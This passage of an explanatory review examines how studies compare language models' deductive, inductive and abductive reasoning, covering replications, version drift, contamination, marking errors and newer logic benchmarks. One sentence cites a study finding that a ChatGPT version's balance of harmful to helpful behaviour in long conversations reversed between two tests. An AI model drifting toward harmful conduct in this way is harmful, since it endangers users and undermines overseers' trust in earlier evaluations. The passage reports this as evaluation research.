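Bang and colleagues say ChatGPT beat fine-tuned models on four datasets, including these two. In the revised paper, the fine-tuned score on the third, the hard StepGame questions, rises from 22.5 to 48.4 per cent, far above ChatGPT's 23.3. The table now shows only three wins, although the text still gives the total as four. The result on the fourth dataset, scientific claims about COVID-19, is more convincing. ChatGPT judged 46 of 50 claims correctly, with a confidence interval of 81 to 97 per cent, and the fine-tuned model scored 74.7.

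A tester who can run the other models should give them the same questions and prompts and mark their answers by the same rules. This allows a paired comparison, which compares the models question by question, so no model scores lower because it received harder questions. If only published scores are available, the tester should at least check that they come from the same dataset, that the questions included the same information, and that success was measured in the same way.

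## Repeating the test on the same model and on GPT-4

In 2023, López Espejel and colleagues repeated much of Bang and colleagues' reasoning test on ChatGPT-3.5 and gave the same questions to GPT-4 and Bard. ChatGPT-3.5 again did better on deduction than on induction. Many of its other scores changed, some by a lot. The two teams may well have tested different versions of the model.

### The replication

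López Espejel and colleagues could not reuse the original questions because Bang and colleagues had not published them. They drew 30 new ones at random from each of eleven datasets, leaving out the questions about time and space and the letter-string analogies. They marked the replies by hand and printed the questions, replies and reference answers in an appendix. Only three of the original prompts were public (for the two bAbI tasks and Pep-3k), so they wrote or borrowed the rest. Their study therefore tests whether the findings hold for new questions from the same datasets, mostly with new prompts. A closer repetition became possible in November 2023, when Bang and colleagues revised their paper and released code for extracting their question sets.

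The table gives ChatGPT-3.5's scores out of 30 on ten of the datasets. It leaves out mathematics, for which Bang and colleagues give two different scores. "Hong Kong" again means Bang and colleagues, and "Novelis" means López Espejel and colleagues. The bAbI scores are for the guided prompt.

| Dataset | Category | Hong Kong | Novelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 15 | Deductive | 28 | 26 |
| EntailmentBank | Deductive | 28 | 25 |
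| bAbI task 16 | Inductive | 20 | 14 |
| CLUTRR | Inductive | 13 | 2 |
| αNLI | Abductive | 26 | 19 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 27 | 21 |
| PIQA | Commonsense | 25 | 24 |
| Pep-3k | Commonsense | 28 | 15 |
| E-CARE | Causal | 24 | 14 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 8 | 16 |

In the Novelis test, ChatGPT-3.5 answered 51 of 60 deductive questions and 16 of 60 inductive ones correctly, compared with 56 and 33 in the Hong Kong test. The gap was 58 percentage points in the Novelis test and 38 in the Hong Kong test. Bard also did better on deduction, with 52 correct answers against 27 on induction. The finding that the models did better on deduction is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap. But both teams used the same four datasets, so their agreement doesn't show whether CLUTRR tests induction.

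The ranking of the other categories changed between the two tests. HotpotQA was ChatGPT-3.5's worst dataset in the Hong Kong test, but in the Novelis test it did better on HotpotQA than on four other datasets. Pep-3k went from joint best to 15 out of 30, the score expected from random guessing when the only answers are plausible and implausible.

Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. If a model is right about 80 per cent of the time, its scores on two random samples of 30 questions can easily differ by up to six, or by up to seven if it is right half the time. The changes on αNLI and HotpotQA are borderline, while those on Pep-3k, CLUTRR and E-CARE are too large to be explained this way. Over all ten datasets, ChatGPT-3.5 got 227 of 300 questions right in Hong Kong and 176 in the Novelis test, so something besides the random choice of questions must have changed too.

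### GPT-4 in both studies

Bang and colleagues tested GPT-4 through the API on 27 October 2023. Comparing their results with Novelis's shows how closely the two studies agree about GPT-4 and helps explain why ChatGPT-3.5's scores changed. If the Novelis questions were harder or the marking stricter, both models should have scored lower. If only ChatGPT-3.5 did, the cause more likely lies in that model or in how it handled the prompts.

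| Dataset | GPT-4, Hong Kong | GPT-4, Novelis | Change for GPT-4 | Change for ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 15 | 26 | 30 | +4 | −2 |
| EntailmentBank | 30 | 27 | −3 | −3 |
| bAbI task 16 | 25 | 28 | +3 | −6 |
| CLUTRR | 28 | 11 | −17 | −11 |
| αNLI | 25 | 25 | 0 | −7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 28 | 25 | −3 | −6 |
| PIQA | 29 | 29 | 0 | −1 |
| Pep-3k | 25 | 18 | −7 | −13 |
| E-CARE | 25 | 25 | 0 | −10 |
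| HotpotQA | 12 | 17 | +5 | +8 |

In the Hong Kong study, GPT-4 got 56 of 60 deductive questions and 53 of 60 inductive ones right, which suggests that it had nearly closed the gap between the two. In the Novelis study, it got 57 and 39 right, a gap of 30 percentage points. CLUTRR accounts for all of this disagreement. On the other nine datasets together, GPT-4 got 225 of 270 questions right in one study and 224 in the other.

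Both teams used the same prompt for Pep-3k, so the wording can't explain why scores fell for both models. The questions or the marking may explain it. All three models in the Novelis test missed the same eight questions, including whether "dog ride cat" is plausible. The reference answer is yes, and López Espejel and colleagues pointed out that some dogs are no bigger than cats, but the GPT models replied that a cat would struggle to carry a dog. Bang and colleagues also read the model's reasons, and a marker who found such an explanation sensible might have accepted the answer.

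HotpotQA scores rose for both models. López Espejel and colleagues included a text passage in each prompt and asked the models to answer from it. Bang and colleagues don't print their HotpotQA prompt. If they gave ChatGPT only the question, it had to recall two facts as well as combine them, which would make the task harder.

GPT-4 scored 25 on both E-CARE and αNLI in both studies, while ChatGPT-3.5's score fell by ten marks on E-CARE and seven on αNLI. Since GPT-4's scores did not change, the new questions were probably no harder. López Espejel and colleagues report that ChatGPT-3.5 often found too little information in an E-CARE question and chose neither option. Their prompt may have contributed to this, because they always asked which option explains the cause, while some E-CARE questions are about effects.

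ChatGPT-3.5 also rejected both options in some αNLI questions. In one, Jimmy has worked on a sculpture for weeks and sighs in relief when he sees that nothing is broken. The model had to choose whether he almost tipped the sculpture over or knocked into it and it shattered. It argued that a man who had almost tipped it over would not have been relieved, and concluded that neither explanation was good. This was poor reasoning as well as a refusal to choose. A newer version of ChatGPT-3.5 might have been readier to reject both options, or the new prompts might have encouraged it to, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

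### The two CLUTRR scores

GPT-4's scores of 28 and 11 on CLUTRR are far too different to be due to chance. The appendix to the Novelis paper allows a closer look at the possible causes.

The Novelis stories may have been longer than those Bang and colleagues used. The examples that Bang and colleagues print require combining two family relations. Of the twelve stories numbered 15 to 26 in the Novelis appendix, ten require combining three, and several also mention people irrelevant to the question. Sinha and colleagues found that longer chains were also harder for their crowd workers.

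The prompt, which told the models to answer "through inductive reasoning", probably hurt ChatGPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5 refused to name a relation in all twelve of these stories. In one, Robin goes car shopping with her husband Eric and her daughter Lisa, and ChatGPT-3.5 replied that the story gave no information about how Lisa was related to Eric. López Espejel and colleagues took ChatGPT-3.5's CLUTRR results as evidence that it lacks reasoning abilities. That conclusion is too strong, because the prompt may have caused many of the refusals. GPT-4 refused in only two of the twelve stories, so refusals explain less of its low score.

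Four of the twelve reference answers are also wrong, because they don't follow from the stories. In one story, Angela is Christina's mother, Christina has a son called Paul, and Paul has a son called Randall. GPT-4 correctly answered that Angela was Randall's great-grandmother, but the reference answer is "mother". In another, Emily's daughter Margaret has a daughter with a man called Marvin. GPT-4 called Emily Marvin's mother-in-law, but the reference answer is again "mother".

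A fifth story has two possible answers. Sandra is the grandmother of Carol and Mark's daughter, so she could be Carol's mother (GPT-4's answer) or her mother-in-law (the reference answer).

GPT-4 therefore gave a correct or defensible answer that differs from the reference in three of the twelve stories. If the markers followed the reference answers throughout, and such cases are equally common across all 30 stories, accepting these answers would raise GPT-4's score from 11 to about 18, still ten short of its score in the Hong Kong test. Story length, the prompt and the version of GPT-4 could explain the remaining gap, but nobody has reported a test that varies them one at a time.

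### Changes in a model under the same name

López Espejel and colleagues say they used the same version of ChatGPT as Bang and colleagues, but they give no version date or settings. GPT-4, which they also tested, came out in March 2023. If they tested all the models at about the same time, their ChatGPT-3.5 was at least three months newer than the one Bang and colleagues used.

The first study's introduction dates the ChatGPT version to 15 December 2022, but its limitations section mistakenly gives the year as 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Bang and colleagues also argue there that updates should hardly affect their results because most updates concerned safety. But an update that makes a model more or less cautious can change how often it declines to guess, and refusals accounted for much of ChatGPT's low inductive score.

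Using the chat page made the results more uncertain. A tester using an API can set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. ChatGPT's web page had no such setting, and Bang and colleagues ran each test only once.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used the API to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a low temperature. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version gave different answers 2.8 per cent of the time for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the answers changed. On a set of 30 questions, these rates would mean one or two changed answers in a rerun and about eight after the update. Reasoning questions may behave differently, but random variation alone is unlikely to explain a loss of ten marks.

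A stable score can hide such changes. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. The newer version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

The result that attracted the most attention was about prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites.

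Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also noticed that GPT-4 would list a number's possible divisors without dividing by them.

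Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, in a revision that AI as Normal Technology dates to 1 August. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In June, GPT-4 classified nearly 99 per cent of all the numbers as composite, which is consistent with the objection.

GPT-4's March score of 84 per cent doesn't prove that it could tell primes from composites, because a much simpler method would have scored almost as well. If it still recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that spotted only those and called nearly everything else prime would have scored about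 82 per cent overall. GPT-4 may have done more than this, since Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies and found the logic mostly sound.

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence GPT-4 had become less capable, only that it responded differently to certain prompts. For example, the June version largely did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its replies about primes averaged about 4 characters, down from 638. An inductive score could likewise shift without any change in how well the model generalises.

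Changes in output format can also make test results misleading. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, the share of its programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent in the June version, which added formatting marks around the code. Once they removed these marks, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, so the newer version was better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

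*ChatLog* (2023) also reports that ChatGPT's score on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, fell from 58.07 per cent in March 2023 to 48.20 per cent in April. The problem persists with newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

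### Questions the model may have seen before

Contamination is hard to rule out when a company doesn't publish its training data. All the datasets in the two studies were public. bAbI had been available since 2015, and EntailmentBank's questions come from even older school tests. A model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without reasoning.

If ChatGPT-3.5 had memorised the reference answers to the colour puzzles in bAbI's task 16, it should have given them whatever the prompt, but with the plain prompt it got at most one of 30 right. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain much of its success on that task, though it could still have helped on other datasets. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4's two CLUTRR scores, since both teams used the same public dataset.

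It also matters which part of a dataset the questions come from. Datasets usually have a training part, a development part for checking progress, and a test part for the final score. López Espejel and colleagues took their mathematics questions from the training part and most of the others from the development parts, using the test part only for bAbI, CLUTRR and EntailmentBank. A developer who keeps test questions out of a model's training data may still train it on the training part. For CommonsenseQA and PIQA, Bang and colleagues had to use the development part because the test questions they obtained came without answers. Withholding answers protects a test, but outsiders then can't mark it themselves.

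Testing can also cause contamination. Typing questions into a chat page sends them to the developer, who may use the conversations to train later models. Publishing questions with their answers, as López Espejel and colleagues did, lets others check the work but also puts the answers on the web.

The most direct remedy for contamination is to use new questions. Chen and colleagues tested programming with the 50 latest easy problems from the website LeetCode, whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. Puzzles like bAbI's are even easier to replace, because a program can generate them with new names, animals and colours. Testers can publish the program and one set of puzzles, and keep another set private for later models. If a model does much better on the old public puzzles than on new ones of the same kind, contamination is a likely reason.

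### Records that allow others to repeat a test

Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, so outside researchers cannot repeat the first study exactly. They can still re-mark the old replies if the testers kept them. The Novelis appendix makes this possible, and readers can use it to find the faulty CLUTRR answers. Two of the 30 EntailmentBank questions in the appendix appear twice, with different supporting facts, so the sample contains only 28 distinct questions. Chen and colleagues also released their prompts and the models' replies.

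A test report should include:

- Each question with its reference answer, the part of the dataset it came from, and how the testers selected it. If they have to keep the questions private for now, they can give the program that generated them.
- The complete prompts, including any standing instructions to the model, and whether each question started a new conversation.
- The full version name of the model, rather than a general one such as "gpt-4", and the dates of the test.
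- Whether the testers used a chat page or an API, with the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. In one of Chen and colleagues' mathematics tests, GPT-3.5 sometimes reached the length limit before it gave an answer.
- Every reply in full, with its mark and the marking rules.
- The results of at least one repeat run with the same version, so that readers can tell ordinary variation from a real change.

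Including an open-weight model in the test also helps, because anyone who keeps a copy of its files can run the same version years later. If its score on the same questions then differs, the change must come from the prompts, the settings, the marking or chance.

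## Comparing deduction and induction on more datasets

The Hong Kong and Novelis teams compared deduction with induction on the same four datasets. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used fifteen, sorted into deductive, inductive, abductive and mixed, where mixed questions need more than one kind of reasoning. The team tested ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that AIwire had described as the basis of ChatGPT. Each model answered with no solved examples, with one, and with three. A later revision added GPT-4, Claude 3, LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral.

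### Scores on fifteen datasets

ChatGPT-3.5 answered all the test questions in eight of the datasets and 1,000 from each of the other seven. Bard and text-davinci-003 answered only 100 per dataset, so their scores could be off by up to ten points either way. These are the zero-shot percentages:

| Category | Dataset | Answer | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | bAbI task 15 | Free text | 85 | 38 | 79 |
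| Deductive | EntailmentBank | Free text | 93 | 84 | 96 |
| Deductive | RuleTaker | Choice | 64 | 42 | 64 |
| Deductive | FOLIO | Choice | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| Deductive | Leap-Of-Thought | Choice | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| Inductive | bAbI task 16 | Free text | 84 | 17 | 73 |
| Inductive | CLUTRR | Free text | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choice | 74 | 81 | 75 |
| Abductive | αNLG | Free text | 9 | 22 | 10 |
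| Abductive | AbductiveRules | Free text | 75 | 23 | 71 |
| Abductive | D*-Ab | Free text | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Mixed | ReClor | Choice | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| Mixed | LogiQA | Choice | 41 | 40 | 48 |
| Mixed | LogiQA 2.0 | Choice | 43 | 55 | 53 |
| Mixed | LogiQA2NLI | Choice | 59 | 58 | 48 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that the models did best on deduction and mostly struggled with induction. If each dataset counts equally, text-davinci-003 scored 74 per cent on deduction and 45 on induction, Bard 74 and 48, and ChatGPT-3.5 57 and 20. But text-davinci-003 and Bard did even worse on abduction, where both scored 42 per cent. Induction comes last for all three models only when each score is divided by the best published result for that dataset. This barely raises the induction scores, because specialised models had nearly solved both inductive datasets.

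ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the other two models on both deduction and induction, mainly because of its scores on the bAbI puzzles and RuleTaker. RuleTaker involves classifying a statement as true or false from given facts and rules, and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 42 per cent on it, which is worse than guessing.

The models differ most on bAbI task 16, the colour puzzles, where text-davinci-003 scored 84 per cent and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 17. If the two are as closely related as AIwire said, ChatGPT-3.5 had probably not lost the ability to infer one swan's colour from another's. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI designed it for conversation rather than complex reasoning. They also found that its faulty explanations on deductive and inductive questions were more likely to contain only the given facts and an answer, with no reasoning. They therefore called it the "lazier" reasoner, much as Bang and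 colleagues had.

Solved examples didn't reliably improve scores. On the colour puzzles, ChatGPT-3.5 rose from 17 to 25 per cent with one example, then fell to 13 with three. On CLUTRR, text-davinci-003 rose from 6 to 23 per cent with one example, but ChatGPT-3.5 got worse with each addition. The examples contained only questions and answers, and Xu and colleagues think that inductive questions may be hard to learn from a few examples that don't show the reasoning. Examples ought to help if a model's main obstacle is not realising it should guess, so the result counts somewhat against blaming ChatGPT-3.5's low scores entirely on unclear instructions. However, a model trained to be cautious may well stay cautious after three examples.

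### The same two inductive datasets

The study broadens the evidence on deduction by using five datasets, three of them new to the comparison. For induction, it reuses bAbI task 16 and CLUTRR, so it adds only more questions of the same types. Three teams now agree that ChatGPT-3.5 was worse at induction, but they would all be wrong if these datasets measure induction poorly.

The colour puzzles may not belong in the inductive category either, by the team's own definitions. In their example of mixed reasoning, James and Sophia are black crows, Emily is also a crow, and the solver must work out Emily's colour. The solver first infers that all crows are black, which is induction, and then applies this rule to Emily, which is deduction. The colour puzzles in bAbI task 16 have the same form. If they are mixed, the only inductive dataset left is CLUTRR, which largely tests the ability to apply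 known family rules.

The bAbI tasks are the best matched pair, and on them two of the three early models did almost as well on induction as on deduction. Text-davinci-003 scored 85 per cent on the deductive task and 84 on the inductive one, and Bard scored 79 and 73. With 100 questions per task, either difference could be due to chance. Only ChatGPT-3.5 did clearly worse on induction, scoring 17 per cent against 38 on deduction.

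The four models added later show a similar pattern. The revised paper calls one of them Claude 3 in the text and Claude 3.5 in the results. These are their zero-shot percentages without an instruction to think step by step:

| Dataset | LLaMA 3.1 | Mistral | Claude | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 15 (deductive) | 89 | 59 | 97 | 98 |
| EntailmentBank (deductive) | 72 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| RuleTaker (deductive) | 62 | 45 | 61 | 59 |
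| FOLIO (deductive) | 53 | 48 | 81 | 70 |
| Leap-Of-Thought (deductive) | 81 | 78 | 55 | 75 |
| bAbI task 16 (inductive) | 92 | 36 | 80 | 91 |
| CLUTRR (inductive) | 39 | 15 | 29 | 33 |

All seven models did better on deduction than on induction on average, but most of them only because CLUTRR was counted as induction. If it were counted as deduction, every model except ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral would do better on induction. GPT-4, for example, would score 70 per cent on deduction and 91 per cent on induction. That wouldn't show that these five models are better at induction, since their inductive scores would then come from a single set of simple puzzles. But the results can't support a general claim about the two kinds of reasoning if reclassifying one dataset reverses the order for most models.

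The later models' scores should also be treated with caution. On αNLI, GPT-4 scored 37 per cent, and the other three scored between 31 and 39. Guessing would score about 50, and GPT-4 did far better than that in the Hong Kong and Novelis tests. Something probably went wrong with the prompts or the marking on αNLI, and the same problem may have affected other datasets.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

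Three of the five deductive datasets offer a choice of answers, while both inductive ones require free text. This could favour deduction, because a model that guesses among two or three options will sometimes be right. The abductive datasets show how much the format can matter. In αNLI a model picks the better of two explanations, and in αNLG, from the same research team, it has to write one. The three early models scored 74 to 81 per cent on αNLI and 9 to 22 on αNLG. Part of that drop comes from marking, since a sensible explanation can differ from the reference answer.

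In this study, however, format does not explain the gap between deduction and induction. The early models found the deductive datasets with answer options harder than those without. On the free-text datasets alone, text-davinci-003 scores 89 per cent on deduction instead of 74, and its lead over induction grows from 29 points to 44. ChatGPT-3.5's lead grows from 38 points to 42. But the free-text datasets are the four that Bang and colleagues used, so matching the formats leaves out the three new datasets and brings back the problem with the earlier comparison. Results on the new datasets mainly show that models that did well on EntailmentBank could still do badly on other deductive tasks.

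Xu and colleagues also marked whether each explanation was logically correct, complete (containing everything needed to reach the answer) and free of redundant facts. They called a reply "rigorous" if the answer was right and the explanation was correct and complete. On EntailmentBank, text-davinci-003 gave the right answer 93 per cent of the time but a rigorous reply only 29 per cent. This fits the suspicion that models can answer many of these science questions from general knowledge. It could also mean that the markers expected more detail than the question asked for.

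On CLUTRR, ChatGPT-3.5 gave right answers 22 per cent of the time but rigorous replies only 8 per cent of the time, while on αNLI the gap was smaller, at 81 and 78 per cent. Its explanations were redundant 94 per cent of the time on the colour puzzles, compared with 23 per cent on the deductive bAbI puzzles. Redundancy doesn't make an explanation wrong, but a model that lists every animal before naming a colour may not have identified which one is relevant.

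The team then classified the errors in faulty explanations. In about 44 per cent, the model started from the wrong point, and in 36 per cent it started well but made a mistake later. The remaining 19 per cent contained no reasoning. Separately, 33 per cent relied on the wrong facts or left out necessary ones, and 27 per cent used invented facts.

### Deduction and abduction in checking claims

In *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024) studied a more practical task than reasoning about made-up examples, which was deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. They split the reasoning from evidence to verdict into steps and labelled each one as deductive, abductive, inductive or analogical. Reaching a verdict can take one step or several of different kinds.

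One claim is that a plane that crashed in the French Alps carried 148 passengers and crew. The evidence lists 144 passengers and six crew, which makes 150, so it refutes the claim by deduction. Another claim is that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence only describes seasons on Neptune. The reference answer is that the evidence supports the claim, which requires the abductive step of supposing that Pluto has similar seasons because it is near Neptune.

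Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues first tested ChatGPT on two small sets of claims. It did particularly badly when the reasoning included an abductive step. In July 2025 they published an expanded version with 1,500 claims and three models: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The error rates below are averages over all models and prompts.

| Source of the claims | Deductive claims | Errors | Abductive claims | Errors |
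|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 471 | 10% | 29 | 32% |
| Online claims about climate | 398 | 16% | 102 | 49% |
| Rumours on social media | 464 | 20% | 36 | 45% |

The models made at least twice as many errors on abductive claims in every set. On the climate claims, they did barely better than chance. The difference is much larger than the one Bang and colleagues found between abduction and deduction, but their abductive questions offered two explanations to choose from, whereas here the models had to generate the explanation.

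The comparison shares a weakness with the colour puzzles. The models had to answer "supports" or "refutes", although a careful reader could say that evidence about Neptune doesn't settle anything about Pluto. In the climate set, the reference answer for 88 of the 102 abductive claims is "supports". A model that tends to answer "refutes" whenever the evidence is incomplete would fail most of them, even if it identified the possible connection. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning first, its zero-shot error rate on these claims rose from 21 to 47 per cent, perhaps because the explanation drew attention to gaps in the evidence.

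The labels are uncertain as well. Doctoral students decided which claims were deductive and which abductive, and their agreement in the three sets ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The study also can't show how induction compares, because none of the 90 claims in a preliminary sample needed it.

### Logic formulas and number sequences

In the datasets so far, a model's general knowledge can help or mislead it. Xu and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions with neutral content to avoid this, and symbolic puzzles remove nearly all of it. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used three kinds of symbolic puzzle, with 100 test questions of each:

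- The deductive task gives several logical formulas and asks which variables must be true and which false to satisfy all of them. For the formulas "A or B" and "not A", the solution is that A is false and B is true.
- The inductive task gives a sequence of numbers and asks for the next. One example is 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The pattern is to double, subtract 4, double, add 3 and start again, so the next number is 106.
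- The abductive task gives formulas, some known variables whose values are hidden, and several goals. The model has to work out which goals the known variables can make true, and which values would do so.

The zero-shot percentages were:

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 55 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 32 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82 | 81 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 67 | 35 |

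Both Llama models did much better on induction than on deduction, the reverse of the 2023 finding. Qwen3-30B did equally well on both, and Qwen3-8B did better on deduction, though by a margin that chance could nearly explain. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.)

These tasks also have problems of construct validity. A solver can find the right values for a set of formulas by trial and error, which is as much search as deduction. The abductive task requires values that would make a goal true, rather than the best explanation of an observation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task for each kind of reasoning.

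Marking may have lowered the deductive scores a little. In the printed example, more than one set of values satisfies all the formulas. A language model marked the replies by comparing them with a stored answer, so if that answer contains only one solution, a correct reply could be marked wrong. This can't account for most of Llama-3.3-70B's errors, because a Qwen model reached 92 per cent on the same task after training.

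Training on worked solutions also raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores, from 14 to 70 per cent on deduction and from 32 to 78 per cent on induction. Its original scores must therefore have been due at least partly to unfamiliarity with these puzzles, and not to a fixed limit on either kind of reasoning.

### Difficulty and the order of the scores

The simplest explanation for the reversed order is that the deductive puzzles were harder. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, designed the original puzzles and set the difficulty of each kind separately. For deduction, they varied the number of variables and formulas and how deeply the brackets nest. Six variables allow 64 combinations of true and false, and ten allow 1,024. The larger puzzles also had more formulas and deeper nesting, and a basic solving program took about a hundred times as long to solve them.

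The induction tasks varied in the number of operations before the pattern repeats, from one to seven. Each operation adds, subtracts or multiplies by a number from 1 to 4, so there are 12 possible patterns of one operation, 144 of two and nearly 36 million of seven. The abduction tasks varied in the length of the chain from the known facts to a goal, the number of goals and the number of irrelevant rules.

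These difficulty scales have no common unit, so we can't equate a formula with ten variables to a sequence with four operations, or "level 2" of one task to "level 2" of another. Suppose a model solves nearly every puzzle with three variables and almost none with twenty, and nearly every sequence with one operation but few with seven. A tester could then make it look better at either kind of reasoning by choosing easy puzzles of that kind and hard ones of the other. Llama-3.3-70B's scores of 33 and 55 per cent therefore depend on the mixture of puzzles in each test.

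The 2023 comparison has the same problem. The hard StepGame questions are also deductive, but each takes nine steps. If Bang and colleagues had used them in place of EntailmentBank and the deductive bAbI puzzles, they would have found ChatGPT-3.5 worse at deduction than at induction.

Comparisons between models are safer, because every model faces the same questions. Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 47 points on the deductive puzzles and by 12 on the inductive ones. The difficulty of the puzzles doesn't explain this difference, so it is reasonable to conclude that Qwen3-8B was relatively stronger on the deductive puzzles. Neither model's scores show which kind of reasoning it was better at overall.

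To compare deduction and induction within one model, a tester should measure accuracy at several difficulty levels for each and publish all the results. Both sets of levels need a common measure of difficulty, such as the number of facts or operations a solver has to combine. A sequence must also be long enough to show its pattern repeating. Otherwise the model has no way to infer the rule, and testers would mistake missing evidence for poor induction.

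### Controlled tests of deduction in 2026

Newer tests do control difficulty in this way, at least for deduction. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 2,880 puzzles in *QMFOL* from rules about a single property or combination of properties, such as "every student who has passed the exam can graduate". They varied the depth (the number of basic rules in the chain) and the width (the number of extra conditions or alternatives in those rules) from 5 to 20 each, and added up to 20 irrelevant rules. The model has to classify a conclusion as true, false or unknown. A language model translated the logic into English, and the team kept a puzzle only if a theorem prover reached the intended answer when the English was translated back into logic.

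Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to high scored 97.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0 per cent. The top two scores are far above any ChatGPT-3.5 achieved on longer deductions, and they hardly fell even at the greatest depth and width. GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3 per cent with reasoning switched off, so the setting made a larger difference than the choice between the leading models.

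Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 made most of its errors by answering "unknown" when the puzzle had a definite answer. When a conclusion was false, it answered "unknown" 88 per cent of the time and "false" only 12 per cent. ChatGPT-3.5 often made the same mistake on StepGame. "Unknown" was the right answer to a third of the puzzles, and GPT-5.4 got 92 per cent of those right, so a test made up only of such puzzles would have made it look like an excellent reasoner.

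Irrelevant rules hurt the weaker models most. As the number of these rules rose from 0 to 20, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 77 to 50 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by less than one point. General knowledge still sometimes interfered. One puzzle includes the false premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 used outside facts about Mersenne numbers (numbers one less than a power of 2) and answered "true", although the premises did not settle whether the conclusion was true.

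*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses an even simpler but longer task. The model reads, in shuffled order, that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl and so on, for a line of 4 to 1,024 people. It then answers a yes-or-no question about the first and last people in the line. Each puzzle also has a reworded version that uses "behind" instead of "in front of" in some statements. A model that has mastered the rule should get both versions right.

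GPT-4.1 averaged 98 per cent with four people and 73 per cent with 1,024; guessing would average 50. At the longest length it got both versions right only 57 per cent of the time. When the same puzzles used "left" and "right", its accuracy on the original version across all lengths fell from 93 to 71 per cent, and it answered "yes" to 78 per cent of those questions, although that was correct for only half. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original version across all lengths rose from 77 per cent with no reasoning to 98 per cent with low reasoning effort and 99.9 per cent with high.

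In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94 per cent of the original puzzles right but only 65 per cent of the reworded ones. This doesn't show that it failed at a deduction of 2,047 steps, because the puzzles have a shortcut. The first person in the line appears in only one statement, as the one in front, so a solver who notices that the question is about the two ends can answer from that statement alone. Jiang and Zhai point this out and treat the number of people as a measure of how much the model has to read, not how many inferences it has to make. The wording also changed in other ways at this length, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

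Neither test includes induction, so they can't show whether the gap reported in 2023 persists in these models. But they show that the old deductive questions are now too easy for such a comparison. If a model gets 99 per cent right on both kinds, the test can't reveal a difference, so a comparison needs deductive and inductive questions hard enough that the model gets some of each wrong.

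## Testing the finding of a rule apart from its application

A typical induction question requires a model to find a rule that accounts for the examples and then apply it to a new case. A model that continues a number sequence wrongly may have missed the pattern, or found it and then made an arithmetic mistake. Both errors count as failures of induction, although the second is a failure of deduction. Most of the scores reported so far depend only on the final answer, so they don't distinguish between these errors.

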